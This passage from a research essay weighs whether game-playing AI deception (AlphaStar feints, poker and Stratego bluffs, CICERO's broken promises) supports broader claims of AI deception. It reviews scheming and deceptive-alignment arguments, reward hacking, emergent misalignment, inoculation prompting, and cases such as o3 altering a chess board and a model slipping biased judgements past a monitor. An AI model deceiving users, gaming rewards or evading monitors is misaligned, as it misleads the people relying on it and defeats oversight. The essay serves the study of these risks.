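In the research on scheming, Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, weak theory, and interpretations that go beyond the results. One of their examples is GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

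Another example closely resembles a feint. In a study of language models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because a model making them deliberately "may be trying to confuse the engine". Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may simply have made a bad move. But they accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, because a model cannot do that by playing badly.

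Their criticisms concern language models, but all four apply to Park and colleagues' account of AlphaStar, which relies on an anecdote, has no count of abandoned attacks for comparison, gives no criterion for telling a feint from a retreat, and uses mental terms. When Washoe signed "water bird", she may have been naming two separate things in front of her, some water and a bird. Similarly, one army going north and another going south may be two unconnected moves.

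AlphaStar has one advantage over Nim as evidence, because nobody prompted it during its games. Trainers cued Nim, and in many scheming studies the researchers write a scenario that pushes the model towards the bad act. If a careful count of the replays did find feints, critics could not attribute them to prompting by the experimenters, though AlphaStar could have learned them from the human recordings.

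Researchers whose experiments the paper criticises have accepted much of the criticism and defended their work against the rest. In defence of anecdotes, they argue that a single case is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, and that it can demonstrate a capability if nothing simpler could have produced the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues are warier. They compare a model's isolated lapse to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake until it happens repeatedly. By the defenders' own condition, a single example of AlphaStar's feint cannot demonstrate planning, because a habit could have produced it.

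The sharper disagreement is about whether words like "believes" and "wants" apply to these systems. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose betrayal of friends on stage is no evidence of the actor's own desires. The reply is that the character does have desires, and that people who use a language model mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so that character's beliefs and desires are what matter for safety. This seems a fair answer for language models, but it doesn't help with AlphaStar, which has no character for those words to describe.

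The defenders also argue that strategic deception cannot be defined without attributing beliefs to both sides. Summerfield and colleagues nearly agree. They say that deceiving someone requires privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth, and they ask researchers to show this by experiment before using the word. The dispute is therefore partly about whether researchers may write "deceives" before the experiment has been done.

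Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, offer a way to settle it. They sort evidence by what it entitles a researcher to claim:

- Behavioural evidence supports the claim that a system does something at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- What they call functional evidence supports a claim about the consequences, such as that the behaviour reliably misleads people.
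- Causal evidence, from experiments that intervene on the system or its situation, supports a claim about why the behaviour happens.

They would treat any claim about intent as unsupported until it has causal evidence, the third kind. By that rule, the surveys describe AlphaStar in language that needs causal evidence, but nobody has yet published even the first kind, a rate.

Gupta and colleagues suggest keeping the word "deception" but tying it to something observable, such as outputs that systematically make an evaluator less accurate. They cite Park and colleagues' definition as a model. They also address the precautionary argument that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring, documentation and further study, provided nobody describes it as settled. A regulator could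 therefore monitor and study AlphaStar's feints without claiming that AlphaStar was pretending.

### What animal researchers did with their anecdotes

The argument is much older than AI. As *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) recounts, the Victorian naturalist George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in the animal's place. C. Lloyd Morgan answered with the rule that behaviour should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

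In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied orders of intentionality to animal behavior. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wants the others to run has first-order intentionality, while one that calls because it wants them to believe there is a leopard has second-order intentionality. The same distinction separates an agent that wants the defending army to move north from one that wants the defender to expect an attack there.

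In *AI deception?*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2024) responds to a news report that said AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". He quotes the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who wrote that it is "clearly possible to deceive" others without attributing mental states to them. He adds that programs had been bluffing at poker and bridge for decades, and nobody talked about them in the same way. This suggests that how readily people see intent depends on more than the behaviour.

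In the 1980s Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne gathered field workers' reports of what they called tactical deception in primates. In a well-known case, a young baboon watched an adult dig up food and then screamed as though under attack. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food. He may have intended his mother to believe that the adult had hurt him, or he may have screamed once for some other reason, got food, and done it again. Critics objected that no number of such reports could decide between these explanations, because none of them controlled for the animal's history.

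The field anecdotes were still useful for choosing what to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the kind of test required with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers have run a real experiment on corvids, the family that includes crows and jays. Some corvids use ruses to protect their hidden food when another bird is watching, and Alon and colleagues cite work which found that only birds that had themselves stolen food did so. A simple reflex to being watched would also have appeared in birds that had never stolen. The result does not prove that the thieves imagined what the watcher was thinking, but it rules out a simple reflex, which the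 field anecdotes could not do.

Researchers can also be too cautious about attributing complex minds. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* argues that fear of anthropomorphism led scientists to wrongly deny that animals such as apes, crows and octopuses had them, which is almost the opposite of the lesson in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The primatologist Frans de Waal likewise warned against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. The lack of evidence that AlphaStar planned to mislead is only weak evidence that it didn't, because nobody appears to have run an experiment that would have found such a plan.

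Morgan's rule is also harder to apply to a neural network than to a monkey, because it is not obvious which explanation is simpler. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to get biased judgements about loan applicants past a monitor by describing some nationalities more critically. They expect this was a reflex rather than a plan, mainly because the task was so narrow. The January version of AlphaStar also had a narrow task, in which an agent could do well with a stock of habits, while the October version had to handle more races and maps. As positions become more varied, an agent needs more separate habits, and at some point tracking what the opponent expects may be simpler.

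## What game theory predicts and what that leaves the examples to prove

A program that plays a game with hidden information well will probably mislead its opponents sometimes, whether out of habit or by planning. Game theory, the mathematics of situations where each player's best choice depends on what the others do, implied this long before anyone could train such a program. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when to bluff in simplified poker in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). How much a feint tells us about AI systems in general depends on how much we should have expected it anyway.

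### A bluff from the rules alone

In a very small poker game, two players compete for a pot of 1 chip. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet 1 chip or decline to bet. If the bettor declines, the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip and comparing hands.

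The bettor always bets a strong hand. Suppose that a fraction b of all bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 chip against a strong hand, so a call is worth on average

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1.

Folding is worth 0, so the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when b = 1/3. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and the bettor can gain by bluffing more. If the bettor bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and bluffs lose money.

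Now suppose that the opponent calls a fraction c of bets. A bluff wins 1 chip when the opponent folds and loses 1 when the opponent calls, so it is worth

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

Giving up with a weak hand is worth 0, so the bettor is indifferent between bluffing and giving up when c = 1/2. When a third of bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half of all bets, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium.

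At this equilibrium, bluffs earn nothing on average, but they help the bettor because they lead the opponent to call bets made with strong hands. Against a bettor who never bluffs, a sensible opponent folds to every bet, and the bettor averages 0.5 chips per deal. A bettor who bluffs with half of the weak hands, so that a third of all bets are bluffs, wins an average of 1.5 chips with a strong hand and 0.75 chips per deal overall.

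The calculation uses only chips and probabilities, so optimal play misleads the opponent whether or not the player wants to. A program that maximised its winnings would make the same bluffs as a player who enjoyed fooling people.

It is less clear that the bluffs meet Park and colleagues' functional definition, which requires a system to cause false beliefs systematically. Before the bet, the opponent should think a strong hand 50% likely, and after it 67%. When the bettor is bluffing, this change moves the opponent's estimate away from the truth. Over many deals, though, the 67% estimate is exactly right, because two thirds of the bets come from strong hands. Most people would still call the bluffs deceptive, and that is the test Park and colleagues prefer.

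Similar reasoning applies to feints. In the two-base game, if every visible march were a real attack, the defender would always respond and a decoy would always work. If every visible march were a decoy, the defender would ignore them all, and the attacker could take the northern base unopposed. A good attacker therefore has reason to mix the two, in proportions that depend on what the forces and bases are worth. Mixing also helps the real attacks, because a defender who has met decoys may hesitate.

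### Programs that found the bluffs

Training can find such strategies. In finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain forms of self-play will reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, given enough computing power and a large enough model. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) states this result and counts StarCraft among these games. If the unbeatable strategy includes feints, sufficiently good self-play should find them. The result doesn't guarantee this for any real training run on a game as large as StarCraft, but it makes a learned feint the expected outcome.

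In two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, researchers have computed a strategy so close to perfect that nobody could beat it in a lifetime of play. Newall (2018), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, compared it with the play of Matt Hawrilenko, a leading professional. Cepheus, the program that plays this strategy, raises with 82.5% of its hands at the first decision and folds almost all the rest. Hawrilenko had raised with 86.8% in a match seven years earlier. Because both raise with most hands, a raise reveals little about the cards. Hawrilenko's study of the game and the program's calculations led to nearly the same way of hiding information.

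Pluribus, the poker program that surveys cite beside AlphaStar, learned by self-play without human games. Park and colleagues credit it with superhuman performance in "heads-up" (two-player) poker, but they also describe it bluffing five professionals at one table. The difference matters a little because the guarantee of an unbeatable strategy covers two players and not six, yet bluffing was still useful to Pluribus in the six-player game.

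A newer example is Ataraxos, which plays the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A weak piece that advances boldly can therefore pass for a strong one. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained Ataraxos entirely by self-play for a few thousand dollars (*Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, 2026). It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

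Players report that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than humans do and uses others that humans consider "altogether too risky to play". Like the commentary on AlphaStar, these reports are observations rather than counts. But Ataraxos had no human games to copy, and even if it had, bluffs that people avoid would be hard to explain as imitation. The reports are therefore better evidence for the learning claim than anything published about AlphaStar.

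Ataraxos also has a belief network, which estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from the network, plays out its candidate moves against each one and favours the moves that turn out well. Nothing in this procedure explicitly represents what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's own pieces, so the belief network doesn't support the intention claim. As in the small poker game, the bluffs can result from a calculation about winning.

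### The instrumental argument

Most people who worry about deception by AI systems are not worried about Stratego. They argue that deceiving others is a useful means to many ends, so capable agents with quite different goals will tend to do it. One can set the argument out in five premises:

1. The agent pursues some outcome.
2. What other people or agents believe affects whether it gets that outcome.
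3. A false belief would help it more than a true one.
4. It can cause the false belief at an acceptable cost.
5. Training, or the agent's own reasoning, finds the deceptive action.

If all five premises hold, we should expect the agent to deceive. "Cost" in the fourth premise has to include the chance of being caught and anything else the agent cares about. An agent that valued honesty for its own sake could see that a lie would work and still decide it wasn't worth telling.

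Competitive games with hidden information satisfy the first four premises almost by construction, which leaves a feint to test only the fifth.

| Premise | In StarCraft | For a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues an outcome | Training rewards winning | Depends on what goals training produced |
| Others' beliefs matter | Players act on guesses about what the fog hides | Usually, since users act on what it tells them |
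| A false belief would help | One player's mistake is the other's gain | Sometimes, but the user often wants the same outcome |
| Possible at acceptable cost | The rules allow it, and a decoy costs a few units | Users may check, developers may penalise it, and the assistant may value honesty |
| Training or reasoning finds it | The open question | Also open |

A feint tests the fifth premise, but that premise requires different things in the two columns. The difference matters even if the generality claim can take the middle premises for granted because it concerns agents whose goals deception does serve. A StarCraft agent has a much easier problem, because it can try a decoy in thousands of games and training strengthens the habit each time it contributes to a win. A general-purpose agent would have to deceive in situations where its training had never rewarded deception, and perhaps after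 training that had penalised it.

The best-known published versions of the argument rely little, if at all, on games. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with goals unlike ours cooperates while weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and acts against them once strong. He reasons from what would serve such a system's goals and assumes the system is intelligent enough to work this out. That makes the fifth premise easy to support, so the argument depends mostly on the first, about which goals the system has.

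Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), ask how training could produce such a system. They describe a model that has acquired its own objective and behaves well in training to stop its developers from changing that objective. To do this, they argue, the model must care about what happens after its next adjustment, understand that training is selecting it for a different objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. An agent can feint in StarCraft without meeting any of these conditions.

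Joe Carlsmith examines the same possibility at greater length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He estimates a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to be one. He is doubtful partly because training may not create such long-term goals, and because faking good behaviour may not preserve the goals it is meant to protect. He cites CICERO's double-dealing in *Diplomacy* only as an example of ordinary lying, which he distinguishes from misrepresenting one's alignment to the people in charge of training.

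A feint deceives a rival about a plan and serves the outcome that the developers rewarded, whereas the systems that Bostrom, Hubinger and Carlsmith describe deceive their developers about the systems' own goals. One of the older examples in Park and colleagues' survey, a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, comes closer to this kind of deception than AlphaStar does, because it misled the people supplying the reward.

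Others do use games to support the argument. The textbook website AI Safety Book states that deception can be instrumentally useful for many goals, citing a Stratego system that learned to bluff without being explicitly trained to. The example supports the fifth premise, but it cannot support the claim about many goals, because the system had only one goal and the game was designed so that bluffing would serve it.

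Park, the survey's first author, has said that deception arises when it is the best way to do well at a training task. Techopedia also quotes him as saying that "Deception helps them achieve their goals." This second claim is about the goals systems have rather than what training selects, and if true, it would apply far beyond the training task.

### How far a feint should move our beliefs

To apply the likelihood ratio to a feint, take some purely illustrative figures. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the generality claim is true. The alternative is that AI systems deceive only where something like a game rewards them for it. If the generality claim is true, a well-trained StarCraft agent will almost certainly learn to feint, say with 95% probability. If the alternative is true, it will still very probably learn to feint, because StarCraft is such a game, so say 90%. After seeing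 a genuine feint, the probability of the generality claim is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The feint has moved this person from 50% to about 51%, and that assumes it really was a feint.

Park and colleagues explain why the second figure is high. They concede that deception is "not so surprising" where training selects for it, and write that a model systematically rewarded for deceiving during training has a good chance of learning how. Earlier in the survey, they say that deception is especially likely to emerge in games with a social element. If the ordinary explanation makes an observation unsurprising, the bottom of the ratio is large, so the concession weakens the survey's use of AlphaStar as a warning.

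With the same figures, a failure to learn feints would have been more informative. It had a probability of 5% under the generality claim and 10% under the alternative, so it would have cut the claim's probability from 50% to 33%. The claim could therefore have failed the StarCraft test, but everyone should have expected it to pass.

More examples of the same kind would not help much. Even ten independent observations, each as weak as this one, would raise the probability only from 50% to about 63%. The bluffs of Pluribus and Ataraxos are not even independent of AlphaStar's feints, because the alternative explains all of them in the same way. Given that training produced bluffs in poker, a bluff in Stratego is close to certain on either view.

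Deception could be stronger evidence when the alternative hypothesis makes it unlikely, such as when the developers tried to prevent it or when deceiving gained the system nothing that its training rewarded. This is why CICERO, which Meta presented as honest, matters more than AlphaStar.

### CICERO

In *Diplomacy*, seven players negotiate in private, without binding promises, and then all move at once. Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta entered their agent CICERO anonymously in 40 online games against people, where it sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

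Bakhtin and colleagues designed CICERO to be truthful about its moves. One part of the program predicts what everyone will do and chooses a good move in response. Another part, a language model, writes messages to fit that plan. To teach the language model how words relate to moves, they labelled each message in their collection of human games with the moves it implied. The labels came from a model trained only on turns where an automatic lie detector had classified the player as truthful. During play, CICERO based its messages about the current turn on the move it was planning to make. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or were strategically poor. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an honest program may tell its victims where it is about to attack.

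Park and colleagues found behaviour in the released game records that does not fit the word "honest". Besides the promise to protect England in the North Sea described earlier, they report that CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, where it played Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

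CICERO provides better evidence than AlphaStar, both because it left messages that anyone can check and because its developers had said it would not deceive other players. Mike Lewis of Meta wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab", and the paper called it largely honest and helpful. If honesty training had been reliable, the records should have contained almost no deception.

Suppose a system built for honesty is 60% likely to break promises if the generality claim is true and 40% likely if deception appears only where a game rewards it. One such case would raise a reader's confidence in the generality claim from 50% to 60%, compared with 51% for the feint. The 40% figure is fairly high because *Diplomacy* is still a competitive game in which betrayal often helps a player win. Park seems to have expected broken promises for this reason. He told Courthouse News that an honesty claim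 about a program in the top 10% had struck him as "very suspicious", and he and his colleagues checked it against the data.

CICERO's design also means that it could break a promise without having planned to deceive. Lewis added that its messages match the actions it "currently plans to take". But CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so its plan could change after it made a promise. Breaking the promise would still be faithless, but the promise may have matched CICERO's plan when it was made.

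Another feature of the design could explain CICERO's longer promises. Its planner supplied moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model worked from moves generated by a model that imitates people. When CICERO promised lasting peace, it may have been saying what a human player in its position would say, without a plan of its own. That might even be true of the North Sea promise, which concerned what France would do after somebody else had moved. It would still be deception on the functional definition, but it would look much less like what the survey calls "premeditated deception". Some of the false messages may also be plain mistakes. Experts rated messages written for 126 situations, before filtering, and judged 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, against 76% for a language model that knew neither the plan nor the state of the board.

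An independent test supports part of this reading. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between CICERO and people who knew a bot was playing. They used a program to compare what each player agreed to do with what that player then did.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 0.76% |
| Humans to CICERO | 1.2% |
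| Humans to humans | 1.5% |

CICERO broke its commitments about half as often as people did with one another. These rates are rough, because only 51% of the broken commitments the detection program flagged were real, and the program missed broader deceptions such as false offers of alliance. Players still suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans.

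Wongkamjan and colleagues also found evidence that CICERO wins mainly through tactics, which bears on the survey's statement that repeated deception helped it win one of the games by a wide margin. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, they let some copies talk normally, restricted others to messages about moves, and gave others random messages from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 territories, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Against people, CICERO won 20 of its 24 games, although it was only about half as good as humans at persuading them. Copies of CICERO may respond to messages differently from people, so these results do not rule out that a lie won a particular game. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO repeats things *Diplomacy* players have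 said before and that its words do not reflect what it is doing.

Meta responded to the survey in May 2024 by telling the New York Post that the models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy" (quoted in a Futurism article reposted by Prophecy Update, 2024). This is a fair answer to anyone who treats CICERO as a sample of how AI assistants behave. It does not answer the survey's more specific charge, that Meta had described the program as honest and its own records showed otherwise. The survey has the stronger case on that charge, even though it overstates how skilled and deliberate the deception was. Meta's method kept most messages consistent with CICERO's plan for the turn, but the published description of the planner includes no reward for keeping promises.

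CICERO is useful evidence about whether developers who try to make a competitive system honest will succeed, which is a narrower question than the generality claim. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the moves CICERO had planned before negotiation began, which it could revise as the players talked. Logging its planned moves when it sends each message would make the evidence stronger. A promise that contradicted the plan at that moment, and that the planner gained from, would be hard to explain as a later change of plan.

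### What the defenders can reply

Those who cite game examples can correctly answer that an existence proof needs only one case, a point critics sometimes forget. A single well-documented bluff by Pluribus or Ataraxos refutes the claim that a machine can mislead people only when a programmer tells it to, however unusual poker and Stratego are. But this answer supports only the existence and learning claims, which few specialists now dispute.

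It was once unclear whether a program would learn to bluff without being taught. Mathematicians knew in 1944 that good poker players should bluff, but not whether a learning algorithm would discover bluffing in a game too large to solve. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, and expensive attempts to reach top-level play failed until Ataraxos. In 2017, when a negotiating program at Meta learned to feign interest in items it did not want and then give them up as a pretended compromise, its developers thought it worth pointing out that nobody had designed this behavior.

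The reply has force because how strongly an observation supports one view depends on what the rival view predicts. Suppose the rival view had been that training rarely discovers deception, even where deception is useful, and that a StarCraft agent had only a 30% chance of learning to feint. The same feint would then raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 76%. Game examples were good evidence against that kind of scepticism, and it would be unfair to call them worthless because they succeeded in persuading people. Today's sceptics mostly accept that training finds deceptive tactics where it rewards them, but doubt that this tells us much about systems trained to be helpful and honest.

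Another reply is that the conditions of these games also occur elsewhere. Sokota and colleagues name financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as settings with hidden information, and expect their methods to work wherever someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Park and colleagues suggest that successors of CICERO could advise politicians and business leaders. If a company trains an agent to win negotiations and rewards nothing else, all the premises of the instrumental argument may hold, and we should expect bluffs for the same reason as in poker. This is probably the best use of the game examples, because it applies them only to systems whose training resembles a game.

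It still leaves out assistants whose developers reward honesty. For these assistants, a learned feint would matter much more if deceptive habits from one narrow task carried over into the rest of a model's behaviour. Researchers can test for this directly on language models.

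## Whether deception trained in a narrow setting spreads to other behaviour

AlphaStar cannot show whether deception learned in one task spreads to other behaviour, because it can only issue commands in StarCraft. It has no way to misdescribe a product or give a false account of its own work. The simulated wrestlers that kept their balance in the wind did transfer a skill from one physical test to another, but they could not tell anyone anything either.

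The same language model can raise a bet in poker, write a sales pitch and answer a medical question, all through text, so researchers can train it to deceive in one setting and test whether it deceives in others. They also need a comparison model that received similar training without the deception, because almost any further training changes how a model answers.

### How training on one question changes the answer to another

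A language model uses one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for everything it does. Training that makes a bluff more likely in one situation changes weights that other situations use too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work with a first-order approximation of this effect. Let xⱼ be the log-odds that the model gives a certain answer in situation j. One training step changes it by about

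Δxⱼ ≈ η Σᵢ Pᵢ ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over the situations i in the training batch, η is the size of the step, and Pᵢ is how hard the rewards push towards that answer in situation i. The term in angle brackets measures how far the same change in weights moves the answer in both situations. If it is near zero, training on i leaves j alone. If it is large and positive, the behaviour spreads.

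In Bottman and Oblomkov's main example, a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. It can either say the function is buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm, or say the function is correct, which no test can prove. The model gets a reward of b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and r for a counterexample that works. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. The model should therefore stay honest if pr is greater than b. One model found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so the reward for a counterexample had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended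 with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

Some of the training did spread. The models also judged correct functions, and when pr/b was 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of those functions correct. Rewarding the models for calling buggy functions "buggy" had led them to say the same of correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated the bracketed terms before training and predicted that this would begin at about pr/b = 2.2. It had not happened at a ratio of 2.

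Researchers can sometimes predict spread from measurements on the untrained model. But this evidence comes from two versions of one question, with the same two possible answers. A bluff in poker and a lie to a customer have less in common than those two versions do. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty only within each task.

They also found that after honesty collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a simple decoder fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the network. The model gave the false answer while its network represented the true one. This is the kind of internal evidence Grey and Segerie's definition of deception requires.

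### Insecure code and reward hacking

The best-known case of narrow training having broad effects is emergent misalignment. In an experiment summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

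Betley and colleagues used two comparison groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational. Neither showed the broad effect. The first group rules out the explanation that any training on code would cause it. The second is more relevant to games because it suggests that the effect depends on what the code implies about the assistant. An assistant that slips a security hole into someone's program harms a person who trusts it, but supplying the same hole for a lesson is helpful.

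The insecure-code result is direct evidence that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour widely. It applies to feints and bluffs only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in two ways. A poker opponent expects bluffs, whereas the user in the insecure-code examples had no reason to expect a security hole. Betley and colleagues also trained models to imitate examples, while an agent in self-play learns to bluff because bluffing wins.

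Reward hacking is closer to a learned feint in that second respect. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to collect the reward without doing what the developers wanted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that hacked its rewards with one that did not, and GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of hacking with a non-hacking baseline. The paper concludes that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour. On its main measure of misalignment, however, the hacking GPT-4o and its baseline both scored 0%. Inside the network, a feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active in the hacking model. A test that only counts bad answers could easily miss a change that small.

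A reward hack also differs from a poker bluff because developers reward the bluff on purpose but don't want the hack, and a capable model can often tell that the hack is unwanted.

### When the training asks for the behaviour

If the educational framing kept training on insecure code from causing misbehaviour elsewhere, a model might also learn to bluff without becoming dishonest in other settings, provided it learns that bluffing is part of a game. Researchers have turned this idea into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the instruction afterwards.

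*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers an explanation of why this can work. If the instruction already makes the model behave as the examples show, training has little left to teach it, so there is less pressure on the model to behave that way in general. Only instructions whose meaning fit the behaviour had this effect. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the technique worked better the more strongly the instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training.

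One can write the idea as

level afterwards ≈ t₀ + k(t* − tₛ).

Before training, the model shows the behaviour at rate t₀ without the instruction and tₛ with it. Training brings the rate to t*, and k is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is removed. Wichers and colleagues expect k to be between 0 and 1 in many settings, because what a model learns in one context usually weakens in another.

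Suppose a model deceives people 5% of the time without a given instruction, and training with the instruction brings the rate to 85% when the instruction is present. Suppose also that half of the increase from training remains when the instruction is removed (k = 0.5). If the instruction had no effect before training, training adds 80 points, and the model ends up deceiving people 45% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction had already raised the rate to 75% before training, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends up deceiving people 10% of the time without it.

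The rules of a game may work like such an instruction. A model told that it is playing poker and may bluff will probably bluff a little even before any training. If so, learning to bluff should spread less to other behaviour than learning to insert security holes or exploit a scoring flaw. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) takes a similar view of a model trained on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves posing as villagers, and everyone debates whom to vote out. It describes the model's deception as an accepted part of play, like bluffing in poker, and as a capability developed specifically for such games.

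So far, though, the connection between inoculation and games is an analogy. *Inoculation Prompting* covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, and leaves open whether the technique works with reinforcement learning. Inoculation can also have odd side effects, as in one experiment where inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how well it learned to write in capital letters.

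The instruction also has to bring out the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to do this, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. Of the ten rewordings the researchers tried, the most effective told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". The rules of a game also assign the model a part, so they might work well too.

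A more serious limit is that framing may hide a behaviour without removing it, because an inoculated model may learn to show the behaviour only when a particular cue is present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites Riché and Warncke's finding that fixed training prompts can tie both wanted and unwanted traits to features of the prompt. A model trained to bluff in what it was told was a game might pass every ordinary honesty test and still bluff in a real negotiation that sufficiently resembled the game. A test for spread therefore needs some situations that resemble the game and some that don't.

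### Competing for an audience

Competition can also teach a model to mislead even when its instructions forbid it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches based on product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source.

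For each source, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, given short biographies, played twenty people who each chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou fine-tuned the first model on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the first model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per task and compared them with the same models before training. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product, and whether each campaign statement or post contained figures that were not in the source.

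| Share of messages flagged | Before training | After training on preferred messages | After training on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Unsupported figures in campaigns, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Unsupported figures in campaigns, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
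| Unsupported figures in posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Unsupported figures in posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, while the untrained model did not name a material. Another trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, which is about three more posts in every hundred. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024, and the model won almost no more sales than before, so better selling can hardly explain the extra misrepresentation. The results were also less consistent when the simulated people had only an age, a sex, an income and similar details instead of a biography. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average,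 but unsupported figures did not change on average in campaign statements and fell in three of four cases in posts.

The experiment also lacks a comparison group that would isolate the effect of competition. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows what changed after training, but any fine-tuning on a model's own writing might make it less accurate. El and Zou could have trained another copy on messages chosen at random from each pair. If that copy invented as many figures, the audience's preferences would not be the cause. An invented figure may also be a mistake made while writing something vivid. The judge could not distinguish mistakes from lies, though the functional definition of deception would probably cover such mistakes if audiences regularly reward them.

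Even so, the result is a reason to expect some spread from games. El and Zou's models had instructions to be truthful, yet rewarding them for beating a rival still seems to have made some of them less accurate. The result applies fairly directly to an agent that a company trains to win negotiations, since the training is much the same. It applies only by analogy to a model that learns poker and then works as an ordinary assistant, because El and Zou tested their models only on new examples of the task they had trained for.

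### Language models that learn games

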